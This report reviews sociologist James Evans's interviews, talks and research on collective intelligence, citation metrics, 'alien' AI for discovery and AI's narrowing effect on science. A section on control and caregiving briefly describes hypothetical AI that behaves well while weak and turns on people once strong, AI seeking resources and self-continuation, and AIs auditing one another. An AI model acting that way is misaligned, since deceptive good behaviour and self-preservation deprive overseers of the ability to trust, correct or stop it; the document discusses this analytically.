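# James Evans's interviews and talks on AI, collective intelligence and science

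## Who James Evans is and what his research says about discovery

James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago who studies how scientists discover things together. Since 2021 he has argued in podcasts, lectures and interviews that artificial intelligence should think differently from people and from other AI, that the way scientists now use it narrows research, and that powerful AI systems need checks and balances like those on governments. He came to these views through the science of science, which uses large datasets to study how researchers choose, carry out, cite and reward research. In the talks he often summarizes a study of millions of papers in a sentence or two.

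Evans studied anthropology at Brigham Young University, worked as a researcher at Harvard Business School and earned his doctorate in sociology at Stanford. He told Michael Garfield, in *James Evans on Social Computing and Diversity by Design*, that a Harvard class on social networks got him interested in mapping the connections between ideas as well as between people. Around 2011 he and colleagues in sociology and computer science started Knowledge Lab, the Chicago research group he directs. He is also an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, and a visiting researcher at Google, where he works on collective intelligence in the Paradigms of Intelligence team.

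Evans's conversation with Garfield for the Santa Fe Institute's podcast *Complexity* is the earliest of the main recordings. Bob Rosenberg dates it to 21 March 2021 in *AI and Us*. On 18 July 2022, LeaderFactor published *Surfing the Boundaries of Order and Chaos with James Evans* on the business podcast *Culture by Design*. Evans gave his best-known talk, *The Case For Alien AI*, at TEDxChicago in 2023. On 27 September 2024, he lectured on *Diversity, Disconnection, Discord, and Other Properties of Collective Intelligence* at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. His long interview with the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* seems to date from about 2025, since he says in it that 2050 is 25 years away. He has also spoken with Paul Rand on the University of Chicago's *Big Brains*, and with RadicalxChange about AI and democracy.

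Some terms recur throughout this report. A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend and in their interest. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or know things that its members could not alone.

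Evans likes to illustrate this last idea with an old example. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a country fair. None of the 787 entrants had it right, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *COMPLEXITY* notes, yet the average of their guesses came within about a pound. The squared error of a crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses (how widely they spread). Spread therefore helps a crowd as much as skill does. If everyone copies the first guess, the variance falls to zero and the average is no more accurate than that one guess. Scientists read, train and judge one another, so their guesses are never independent, and much of Evans's research examines the consequences.

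### Crowded fields, large teams and older scientists

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that publishing more papers in very large fields may not bring more discovery. They examined about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, from 1960 to 2014, and proposed two mechanisms. First, readers with too many papers to read place each new one by its relation to a few famous ones, and authors learn to write accordingly. Second, new ideas interfere with one another's spread, much as sand dropped too fast on a pile causes many small slides but no avalanche.

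The citation counts fit this account. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The bottom half's share fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Across fields, the ranking of the fifty most-cited papers is more stable when more papers are published, with a year-to-year rank correlation of 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000.

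Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, on which a good deal of Evans's later argument depends. Take a paper, and count the later papers that cite it without citing its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only the references (k). Then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A score near 1 means that later authors cite the paper instead of its predecessors, and a negative score means that they mostly cite them together. Chu and Evans estimate that 49% of papers score above zero when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 13% when it publishes 100,000. The share in the top 5% of all scores drops from 8.8% to 0.6%.

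On *Big Brains* Evans described this as an exponential decline in the number of new ideas that enter a field's canon. The figures are less stark, since 8.8% of 1,000 papers is 88 and 0.6% of 100,000 is 600. The larger field still produces more highly disruptive papers, but at a far lower rate per paper. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes, though field size matters even after they account for the passage of time. They also say that a field can advance while its most-cited papers stay the same, as molecular biology has since 1982, with the same 1976 article ranked first every year. A writer in Physics Today wondered whether averages over a category as broad as applied physics might produce spurious correlations.

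Within fields, team size matters too. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while small teams tend to disrupt them with new ones. The sociologist John Walsh pointed out in The Conversation that the effect appears even as teams grow from one to ten people, and suggested that a small team risks less money and fewer careers. Evans told both Rand and Carroll that a large team is like a film studio that picks *Transformers 9* over an odd independent script because the sequel will earn nearly as much as the last one. A small team cannot take on the research equivalent of a sequel, he explained, so it searches older literature and looks further from its own field.

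Evans therefore said in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should act more like venture capitalists than big banks, backing many small, unconnected efforts while knowing that most will fail. Jason Owen-Smith, one of the two inventors of the disruption index, took a milder view in The Scientist, saying that science needs large teams to strengthen existing ideas as well as small ones to take risks.

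Evans's newest and most disputed finding is about age. In *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and Evans followed 12.5 million scholars who had published between 1960 and 2020. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that the average age of the works a scientist cites rises by about a month with each year of their career. Older scientists link previously unconnected work more creatively than younger ones do, but their papers are less disruptive. Evans had earlier told Carroll that scientists start to police their field from about the tenth year of their careers. He said they disproportionately criticise younger authors' papers, often in the same paragraph in which they cite their favourite papers, which on average appeared a year before their own first paper. He told Steimer, more harshly, that older scientists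 are "largely immune to new ideas".

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) re-examined the study's data in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. The study had contrasted youthful, disruptive China and India with the ageing United States. But Larrègue and Gingras found that the countries with the highest share of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), with India 26th and China 66th. The top ten were mostly small research systems, averaging 1,836 publications against 27,196 for the bottom ten. They suggest the index may pick up authors who replace internationally shared references with local ones.

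Larrègue and Gingras also attack the evidence on retirement. Cui and colleagues had compared American with British papers around 1994, when mandatory retirement ended at US universities, and concluded that the change made American scientists cite older work. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the gap is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999 and amounts to about 0.3 years, while references in both countries have been growing older for decades. A gap that small and brief is weak evidence for a retirement policy. The age pattern itself looks better supported. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) tested several other citation measures and found that they also decline as scientists' careers lengthen, with the disruption measures declining most strongly.

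### Abduction, or why outsiders solve insiders' problems

Evans starts with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to explain how unfamiliar ideas enter science if large fields, large teams and long careers all favour familiar work. Deduction works out what must follow from things already accepted, and induction generalises from many observations. Peirce thought neither explained where new hypotheses come from, so he added a third kind of reasoning, abduction. In abduction, someone notices a surprising fact and finds an explanation that, if true, would make it unsurprising, which is a reason to take the explanation seriously.

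Peirce located this process in one person's mind, partly in the subconscious, while Evans describes it as happening across a community. He told Carroll that a field's insiders, its "priest class", are best placed to notice a surprise. They have read the literature and know what everyone expects, so they see at once when an experiment violates those expectations. But their training has also given them the same ideas as their colleagues, and those ideas have just failed. A resolution tends to come from people who were never part of the field and who bring patterns from a distant one.

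These outsiders are seldom invited. A mixed team of insiders and outsiders would first have to agree that the project makes sense, and early on nobody can. Instead, a group from one discipline goes to another and publishes there, as physicists did in molecular biology. Evans calls this an expedition. He adds that researchers are often exposed to the right outsiders by accident. Disciplines are ranked by status, so electrical engineers cite physicists more than physicists cite them. When someone in a higher-status field cites work from a lower-status one, that work tends to attract more disruptive attention. The borrowed idea often comes from a person at the same university, or even from a spouse in the lower-status field. Evans also defends disciplines because they supply ideas to borrow. He told Carroll that if all research became interdisciplinary, there would be no distinct traditions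 left to borrow from.

### The "crystal ball"

The quantitative evidence for this comes from a prediction model, which Evans called a "crystal ball" in his TEDxChicago talk. His team trains it on tens of millions of papers and patents, waits a year, and checks which new combinations of ideas it predicted. He said that it predicts more than 90% of them, but that those it cannot predict are the most important. He then proposed inverting the model to build what he calls alien AI, which would suggest ideas that scientists are unlikely to reach.

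The published study is Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*. It covers nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Shi and Evans reduce each paper to its contents (keywords) and its contexts (the journals it cites), and model the two separately. Every keyword i receives a set of weights θ, one for each hidden dimension d, which add up to 1; the dimensions turn out to resemble scientific fields. It also receives a number r for its salience, or how readily it comes to scientists' minds. For a set of keywords h, the expected number of papers that combine them is

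λ(h) = [ Σ over d of Π over i in h of θ(i,d) ] × [ Π over i in h of r(i) ]

The first bracket is the probability that all the keywords belong to the same dimension, and the second grows with their popularity. In this model, scientists combine things that are close together and already prominent. A published combination counts as more surprising when its probability is lower.

To test the model, Shi and Evans gave it combinations of keywords that scientists went on to publish the next year, mixed with random ones. It ranked a real combination above a random one 98% of the time in biomedicine, 97% in physics and 95% in patents. Statisticians call this figure the AUC. These are strong results, but they don't mean the model foresaw over 90% of new combinations. A field with 10,000 keywords has about 167 billion possible sets of three. At an AUC of 98%, more than three billion random sets would,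 on average, still rank above a real one, so nobody could use the ranking to identify next year's papers.

Shi and Evans have described this result differently over the years. In an earlier version of the abstract for *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, they wrote that their models predicted more than 95% of next year's combinations. In the 2019 version, they instead reported an AUC of 95%. In 2023, they listed as a limitation that the task tests how well the models separate real papers from random ones, not how accurately they predict all published papers. Evans returned to the stronger interpretation in his TEDx talk.

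His other claim, that the model misses the most important ideas, has better support if "important" means highly cited. Shi and Evans call a paper a hit if it is among the 10% most cited of its year. In biomedicine, nearly half of the papers whose contents and contexts together were most surprising were hits, about five times the ordinary rate. The paper that introduced Fura-2, a fluorescent dye that binds to calcium, ranks in the 99th percentile for both content and context surprise and has more than 16,000 citations. The longest expeditions, in which authors published furthest from their own backgrounds, were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to yield a hit, and they predicted hits better than unusual careers or teams did.

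Two details weaken Evans's claims in the talk. He told the audience that unpredicted ideas win awards as well as citations, but Nobel-winning papers combined surprising contents with lower-than-average surprise in their contexts. Juries seem to like novelty that stays within the discipline. Among patents, expeditions had no significant link to hits. The sample also contains only papers that passed peer review. Evans says that most expeditions fail, and those failures are largely absent from the data, so a scientist who sets out on one can't assume five times the ordinary chance of a hit.

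### What citations can and cannot show

Larrègue and Gingras object to the score itself as well as to the study of ageing. A paper cited by only three later papers, two of which don't cite its references, scores (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Nobody would call that paper a breakthrough, yet its score would be far above the 0.0256 that was enough for the top 5% in Chu and Evans's data. Scientists cite for many reasons, including persuasion and habit, and no agreed theory connects those reasons to the worth of the work. Averaging over millions of papers does not remove the problem if the reasons differ systematically between countries, disciplines or generations.

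The objection applies to some of Evans's findings more than others. Citations record what researchers chose to acknowledge, so they can directly support the claim that crowded fields keep citing the same few papers. Much more evidence is needed to conclude from older references that the science is worse.

In his talks Evans treats surprise and disruption as if they were the same kind of advance, which the research gives reason to doubt. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) compared novelty, meaning unusual combinations of sources, with disruption in about 41 million articles and found that papers with more of one tend to have less of the other. Its measure of novelty is closely related to the one in the Shi and Evans model, but not identical. The study of ageing shows the same split, with older scientists scoring higher on novelty and younger ones on disruption. Whether a field needs more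 outsiders, more young people or fewer papers may therefore depend on which kind of advance it lacks.

Some of the evidence relies less on citations. Shi and Evans checked their scores against biomedical papers that expert reviewers had labelled by hand, and found that surprising contents were associated with the label "New finding" and surprising contexts with "Controversial". *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) scores each paper against the map of ideas in its own year and again against the map two years later. This shows whether other scientists moved towards it, though they may have moved towards a mistake. Replication is a closer test of whether a result is true. Evans told Rand that in clinical trials and in hundreds of thousands of papers on how chemicals affect genes, findings from one dense cluster of collaborators held up less often elsewhere. In a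 pattern that recalls Galton's fairgoers, the chances of replication rose with each independent community that studied the question.

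## The case for AI unlike people, and how to keep it in check

If discoveries tend to come from outsiders and there are few of them, one remedy is to build AI that can act as an outsider. Evans (2021) presented this idea in *Designing Alien Artificial Intelligences*, a talk to PSW Science, a scientific society in Washington, on 9 April 2021. He opened by asking what kind of AI people want, and gave his fullest answer at TEDxChicago two years later.

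Evans rejects AI that imitates people. In Alan Turing's "imitation game", a machine succeeds when a judge can't tell its replies from a person's, which makes human ability the target. Evans told Garfield that with more than seven billion people on Earth, it can't be strategic or ethical to invest in machines that displace them. Such machines also learn from what people have already done, so he expects them to add little new.

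Evans also rejects the idea of an objective AI, like Spock in *Star Trek*, that would rise above human bias. In his TEDx talk, he argued that no perspective exists outside all perspectives, and that if one did, it wouldn't care about the things people care about. He concluded that AI should be as different from people as possible while still able to communicate with them, which is what he means by alien AI. People still have a role in the work, because their confusion shows which problems need solving.

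Both rejections have weaknesses. Calculating machines ended the job of human computer, although Garfield offered the calculator as an example of a tool that is nothing like a person and helps people instead of replacing them. A machine unlike people can still displace them if it does the work more cheaply. And the weight of an ox doesn't depend on the observer's perspective, so Evans's point about perspectives applies better to choosing questions than to answering them.

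Evans uses hybrid vigour in biology to explain how different AI should be from people. When two populations that have adapted to different environments interbreed, their offspring are often stronger. Populations from the same environment have little new to give each other, and those that have drifted too far apart can't breed at all. He told Garfield that people and AI likewise need a partial common language. He thinks a complete one, in which every symbol had a single fixed meaning, would speed up innovation at first and then harm it, because concepts could no longer branch into new ones. The comparison doesn't establish how much difference is best, but Evans and Jamshid Sourati, a researcher at Knowledge Lab, have tried to measure it.

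### A model that avoids scientists

Sourati and Evans started from the work of the information scientist Don Swanson in the 1980s. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood. Another showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody worked in both areas, so nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment until Swanson did, and later experiments supported his proposal. They wanted to find such gaps automatically.

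This requires knowing what scientists already work on. Evans told Axios in *AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas* (2023) that most AI for discovery is "ignorant of what scientists are doing". Sourati and Evans (2021) had made the same criticism of models that learn only from published findings in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*.

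Sourati and Evans give the fullest account of their alternative in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). They treat each paper as a link between its authors and the materials and properties it mentions. A random walk starts from a property such as ferroelectricity (reversible electric polarization) and moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to a random author or material in that paper, then to another paper with the same author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. A step from author to author represents a conversation, one from author to material represents research experience, and one from material to material represents reading.

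For each property, Sourati and Evans ran 250,000 walks through the previous five years of papers. They removed the authors from the walks and treated each walk as a sentence. A standard language tool then placed items close together if they often occurred near each other in these sentences. The model's predictions are the 50 materials closest to the property. A material ranks highly if scientists are likely to connect it with the property soon.

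Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, had used the same network to do the opposite. This human-avoiding model gives each material x two scores. A(x) is its distance from the property along the shortest path through papers and authors. P(x) is its scientific plausibility, which they estimate from how similarly published abstracts use the words for the material and the property. They rank the materials on each measure and convert the ranks to a common scale on which 0 is average. In simplified notation, the final score is

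s(x) = β·A(x) + (1 − |β|)·P(x)

The setting β runs from −1 to 1. At −1 the model looks only for what scientists will reach first, at 0 only for what is plausible, and at 1 only for what is remote. The following materials and scores are invented:

| Invented material | A | P | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and plausible | −1.0 | 1.2 | **1.0** | **1.2** | 0.54 | −1.0 |
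| Distant and plausible | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 | **0.92** | 1.2 |
| Very distant and implausible | 1.8 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.51 | **1.8** |

The model ranks the near material above the distant but plausible one until β becomes moderately positive, when the order reverses. At the extreme, the model recommends nonsense.

### How well the predictions did

Evans told Garfield that an earlier model trained only on the text of papers predicted energy-related materials with about 40% precision, and that including people raised this to 85 or 90%. In their 2023 paper, Sourati and Evans report an average gain of about 100%. They used 1.5 million articles and about 100,000 compounds, made predictions as of 2001 and checked them against papers up to 2018. The gain was 43% for about 4,000 existing drugs and 100 diseases.

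Precision here is the share of the 50 predictions that later came true, but a prediction about a material counted as true if a later paper merely mentioned the material together with the property. Including authors also explains only part of the gain. When Sourati and Evans left authors out of the walks, the model still did substantially better than the text model, perhaps because it ignored vague words in the abstracts. In a version built on a different kind of neural network, adding authors produced useful gains but fell well short of doubling precision, which rose from 48% to 62% for thermoelectric materials, from 50% to 58% for ferroelectric ones and from 58% to 74% for photovoltaic ones.

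The COVID-19 results are the most striking. Of the drugs and vaccines that the two main versions of the model picked as of the start of 2020, 36% and 38% had entered clinical trials by the end of the year, against 10% for the text model. By July 2021 the figure was 42%, against 12% for the text model. Sourati and Evans call the model's rates 350 to 400% higher, but they are about 3.5 to 3.8 times as high, which is 250 to 280% higher. About 7% of all the drugs they considered entered a trial, so the model did far better than chance.

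One of the model's picks was progesterone, which few earlier papers had connected with coronaviruses. The walks reached it through research on immunology and sex differences in disease. Researchers then began trials of the hormone, partly because fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19. But Sourati and Evans counted every drug that entered a trial, whatever the trial found, so they showed that the model could predict what doctors would try. The announcement for the PSW Science lecture made a much stronger claim, saying the talk would describe how such AI was leading to "effective COVID-19 vaccines".

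The model could also predict which scientists were likely to make discoveries. For thermoelectric and ferroelectric materials, 40% of the 50 authors it ranked highest published a discovery within a year. Sourati and Evans worry that someone could use it as a "scoop-machine" to get to other scientists' results first.

### What happens when the model avoids people

Sourati and Evans could not use later papers to determine whether the human-avoiding model works, because its best proposals are those that nobody publishes. As β rose, fewer of its proposals appeared in later research, and those that did took longer to appear for most of the properties studied. To judge the unpublished proposals, they used scores from physical theory and biological databases, which they had for 178 of 404 properties. For thermoelectric materials, they calculated the power factor, one component of a material's efficiency.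 For diseases, they measured how close a drug's protein targets lie to the disease in a network of interacting proteins.

The chance of human discovery dropped sharply as β turned positive, but the average theoretical score did not collapse until β was close to 0.4. Below that, it was often higher than the average for materials that scientists had discovered. Evans comes closest to quantifying hybrid vigour with the finding that the model did best when β was between 0.2 and 0.3, which gave most weight to plausibility and some to avoiding people.

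All of this evidence comes from calculation and simulation. A good power factor doesn't guarantee an efficient material, and a drug that acts near the right proteins may still do nothing for patients. On *Big Brains* in June 2025, Evans said his team was working with laboratories to test the proposals. In 2021 he had told Garfield that the proposals were no less likely to work than those of scientists. In 2023 he went further, telling the TEDx audience that they appeared more successful on average and that the model generated materials that can cure disease, though no experiment had yet shown this.

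*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea independently on 16,068 papers about large language models. Sourati and Evans's distance measure largely failed there, because AI researchers publish so widely that nearly any two ideas are within two steps of each other. Artiles and colleagues instead trained one model to judge whether ideas fit together and another to judge whether existing researchers would combine them. Using only papers from before 2025, they picked 10,000 of 1.14 million possible combinations and checked which appeared in 2025. When they picked by fit alone, they found 762, of which 29 were completely new. When they gave a weight of 0.4 to avoiding combinations researchers were likely to make, they found 453, of which 40 were completely new. With a weight of 0.9, they found none.

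They also compared their system with the language model Claude. When they asked Claude for 300 ideas one at a time, it produced the equivalent of only 57 distinct ones, against 225 for their system. When Claude produced all 300 together, the figure rose to 198. The results give some support to Evans's suspicion that AI trained on human writing stays close to familiar ideas, but much of the repetition came from asking for the ideas one at a time. Expert raters, who saw only ten ideas from each system, gave both the same average score for quality.

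Artiles and colleagues warn that a model of this kind can't distinguish an idea that researchers have overlooked from one they avoid because it is dangerous. In a field such as virology, researchers may have good reason to leave some ideas unexplored.

### Caregiving instead of control

Evans told Garfield that AI with different abilities will probably also have different goals. He therefore disagrees with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in his account treat AI as a problem of control. He says the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls this the "Stepford Wives" approach, after the story of men who replace their wives with obedient robots. In the TEDx talk he objected that making AI want exactly what people want "forces them to do what we do and not more".

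Evans prefers caregiving, an idea he credits to Gopnik, the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. A caregiver accepts that an AI may have abilities the caregiver lacks and helps it discover them, whereas someone who controls an AI decides in advance what it may do. Evans admits that caregiving puts people in a lower position and that they may come to understand very little of the knowledge their machines contain. He calls this precarious but finds giving up the benefits inconceivable.

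His objection to control treats two kinds of difference as one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes ideas that people were unlikely to form from goals that diverge from what people intend. The human-avoiding model is alien only in the first sense. Sourati and Evans wanted better materials and drugs, as other researchers do, but set β so that the model would search where those researchers were unlikely to look. Their work suggests that AI can produce unfamiliar ideas without pursuing unfamiliar goals.

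Evans is only partly fair to Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. But he also wants the machine to be uncertain what those preferences are and to learn about them from people's behaviour. His proposal doesn't limit the machine to methods people have already thought of.

The uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the machine's owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while letting the owner decide is worth 8, as long as the owner can recognise and prevent the bad case. Russell's machine is more open to correction than the obedient robots in Evans's comparison.

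It is unclear how caregiving would work with an AI that becomes stronger than its carers. Children also outgrow their parents, but they share their parents' human nature and depend on them for years. Evans doesn't explain what would replace that shared nature and dependence in an AI built to be alien. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while it is weak because it needs people's trust, and turn against them once it no longer does. If so, its good behaviour during its upbringing would be little evidence of how it would behave later.

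### Several goals and several AIs

Bostrom is also known for the example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. Evans told Garfield that this results from pursuing a single objective. He compared it to Goodhart's law, which holds that people learn to raise a measure without improving what it was supposed to measure. When people look for a partner or a good idea, he said, they weigh many qualities, including some they couldn't name in advance. He wants AI to balance competing objectives similarly, and considers this part of making wise decisions.

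Giving an AI several objectives helps with Goodhart's law, because several measures are harder to cheat than one. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to gather resources and keep itself running, since an AI with five goals has those reasons too. Designers may also add the goals together, as Sourati and Evans add A and P, and then the AI is again maximising one number. Competing objectives offer more protection when different AIs have them and can stop one another.

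In the TEDx talk, Evans proposed that some AIs should audit, regulate and discipline others, in what he calls an ecology of AIs. He compared this to how people have dealt with powerful and unpredictable agents since Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. A parliament controls the king, and courts control the parliament. He repeated the argument to Carroll, adding that safety and innovation both come from institutions that partly oppose each other. He later developed it into institutional alignment, which would govern AI agents through roles, rules and mutual oversight.

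This is a better answer than caregiving to the problem of a stronger AI, but it needs a balance of power. King John had the pope annul Magna Carta within months, and the barons went to war. Bostrom had considered placing an AI among others of similar strength, but thought this would fail if one became much stronger than the rest. The auditors must also make different mistakes from the AIs they audit. As with Galton's crowd, adding more auditors doesn't help if they all miss the same things.

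Evans sees a commercial obstacle to this kind of diversity. He told Carroll that AI companies would love to be monopolists, each selling "the one true AI product" with all the diversity anyone needs inside it. He doesn't believe such a product could keep producing surprises for long. If two communities have to share one conference room, he said, they will discuss only half the ideas they discussed apart. Evans is a visiting researcher at Google, one of the companies in this market.

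### Extinction and the course with Daniel Holz

At the end of the interview, Carroll asked about a course on the end of the world that Evans taught at the University of Chicago with the physicist Daniel Holz. Evans answered that mammal species last about 3.5 million years on average, and that humans have existed for perhaps 200,000. At that average, we would have about 3.3 million years left, but the longest plans he could think of ran to 2050. He said that Holz, who has worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, worries most about sudden disasters such as nuclear war. Evans named AI alongside nuclear power and environmental change as powers that could get out of control.

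The average lifespan of mammals is a poor guide to these dangers, since no other mammal has built nuclear weapons or AI. Evans used it mainly to show how short-term people's plans are. He blames this partly on the standards of science. In much of economics, for example, a claim hardly counts as knowledge unless a study has identified a cause by an approved method, and nobody can run such a study on the end of humanity. He therefore wants researchers to also use stories and science fiction to imagine dangers in more detail. He said that students arrived anxious about climate change and other threats, and that discussing what could be done gave them a sense of agency.

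His remarks on extinction fit awkwardly with his enthusiasm for risky research. His advice to back many attempts, most of which will fail, is sound when people survive the failures and can learn from them. But he told Carroll that humanity is a single experiment, and an AI that overpowered both its carers and its auditors could end that experiment.

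## AI in science: faster careers, fewer topics

While Evans was designing AI to avoid the paths scientists usually take, he was also studying how scientists used the AI they already had. Riddle (2026), in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, reported for NPR that a colleague had told Evans how much AI was helping people get ahead. Evans wanted to know how it was affecting science as a whole.

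He took up the question with Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They released a first version of their study in December 2024 and published the final one in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. Most of their evidence predates ChatGPT, and the methods they count as AI include older statistical techniques such as logistic regression.

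### How they measured AI use and breadth

Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They first gave it about 26,000 papers from AI journals and conferences, and a larger random sample of other papers for contrast. They then used the model to find more journals that mostly published AI research, and trained it again on those. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers. The model had an F1 score of 0.875 against their labels, where 1 is perfect and the score combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model catches. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the full collection.

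A second model turned each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each discipline, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random. They found the centre c of each group and measured how far away its most distant paper was:

knowledge extent = max over i of ‖p(i) − c‖

Here p(i) is the position of paper i. Across 1,000 such draws, the median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

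Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, and adding those papers to the literature doesn't remove the others. Science as a whole narrows only if AI projects take people and money from other work. Evans believes they do, but the 4.63% figure doesn't measure that.

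The other collective result concerns how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. If n papers cite it, they can make at most n(n − 1)/2 citations to one another, and engagement is the share of those they make. Ten papers could make 45 citations, so nine would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing AI research, which would leave about seven citations in this example. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds" because their members all cite one popular paper but seldom each other. Papers in emerging fields tend to cite one another densely.

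They also suspect that members of these crowds unknowingly repeat each other's work. In 590 million pairs of papers with a source in common, the closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 77% closer than the closest pairs that did. This is weak evidence of duplication, because pairs without a citation outnumbered the others by more than ten to one and so had many more chances to include an extreme case.

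### How much AI helps a career

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. (The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* gives 4.85.) Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that physicists who used AI averaged 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who didn't. AI users took 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for others, where Hao and colleagues counted a paper's last author as the project's leader.

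The first version, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, had given very different career figures:

| Measure | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Share flagged as using AI | 1.57% | 0.75% |
| AI users' papers, relative to others' | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| AI users' citations, relative to others' | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
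| Head start in leading research | about 4 years | 1.37 years |
| Difference in breadth of topics | −4.96% | −4.63% |
| Difference in engagement | −24.4% | −22% |

The collective results barely changed between the first version and the one in *Nature*, but the head start shrank by about two-thirds and the gap in papers tripled. On Big Brains in June 2025, Evans said that AI users get tenure 2.3 years early. That figure matches neither version, and first appearing as last author isn't the same as getting tenure. In the first version, AI users were also 32% more likely than others to ever lead research. In *Nature* they were about 14% more likely, and in some disciplines the difference was not statistically significant. The direction of the career results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

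Projects that used AI also had smaller teams. They averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on projects without AI. The difference was smaller for established scientists, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. Young scientists who use AI may advance faster, but these projects have fewer places for them. Evans's earlier work had linked small teams with unusual ideas, but being small doesn't seem to have kept the teams using AI from covering a narrower range of topics.

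### Why AI might finish fields instead of starting them

Evans blames the narrowing of topics on the supply of data. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used AI more on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to AI use. On Big Brains, Evans said scientists had gathered so much data on certain problems because they already thought those problems were their best bets. Neural networks need enormous amounts of data, so scientists now apply them to the same problems. He said they were "killing off or finishing fields that already existed" and not yet using AI to create new ones.

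This leaves out questions with little data. Evans told Carroll that these include the origins of space, time and language, which predate any institution that could have kept records. On *Big Brains* he added questions that connect different scales, such as how the behaviour of particles affects biochemistry or even societies. The signal from the lower level looks so faint that nobody has collected the data.

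In the NPR interview, he called the result a public goods problem. One scientist using AI on a well-studied problem does no harm, but if everyone does it, few are left to start anything new. He told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that scientists would end up competing over "smaller and smaller performance advantages until the differences are meaningless".

The study supports his point about data better than his point about finishing fields, since Hao and colleagues didn't count how many fields opened or closed. Their closest evidence for the latter is low engagement, because new fields usually have a lot of it. But the papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground on average than those that cite other papers, so a single AI paper may be useful in more places.

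### Is AI the cause?

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused these differences. Scientists who use AI may have been more successful to begin with. The career data also define an AI user as anyone who has published an AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with five papers would have about a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 100 papers about 53%. Comparing the output of groups sorted this way would make AI users look more productive even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues found that the gap remained among scientists with similar early careers. That makes it less likely that the sorting explains the whole gap, but scientists who start out alike can still differ in money, ambition and the laboratories they join.

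The finding about topics faces a different objection. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who has written with Evans, discussed the study in the Programmable Mutter post *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. In the comments, a reader named Conor, who works at Google DeepMind, replied that BERT picks out papers with a shared vocabulary, such as "neural network". Papers that share words also lie closer together in the space that Hao and colleagues used to measure breadth, so some of the narrowness may come from how they selected the papers. This is a serious problem for a difference in breadth of less than 5%, but it matters less for the 22% drop in engagement, which they calculated from citations.

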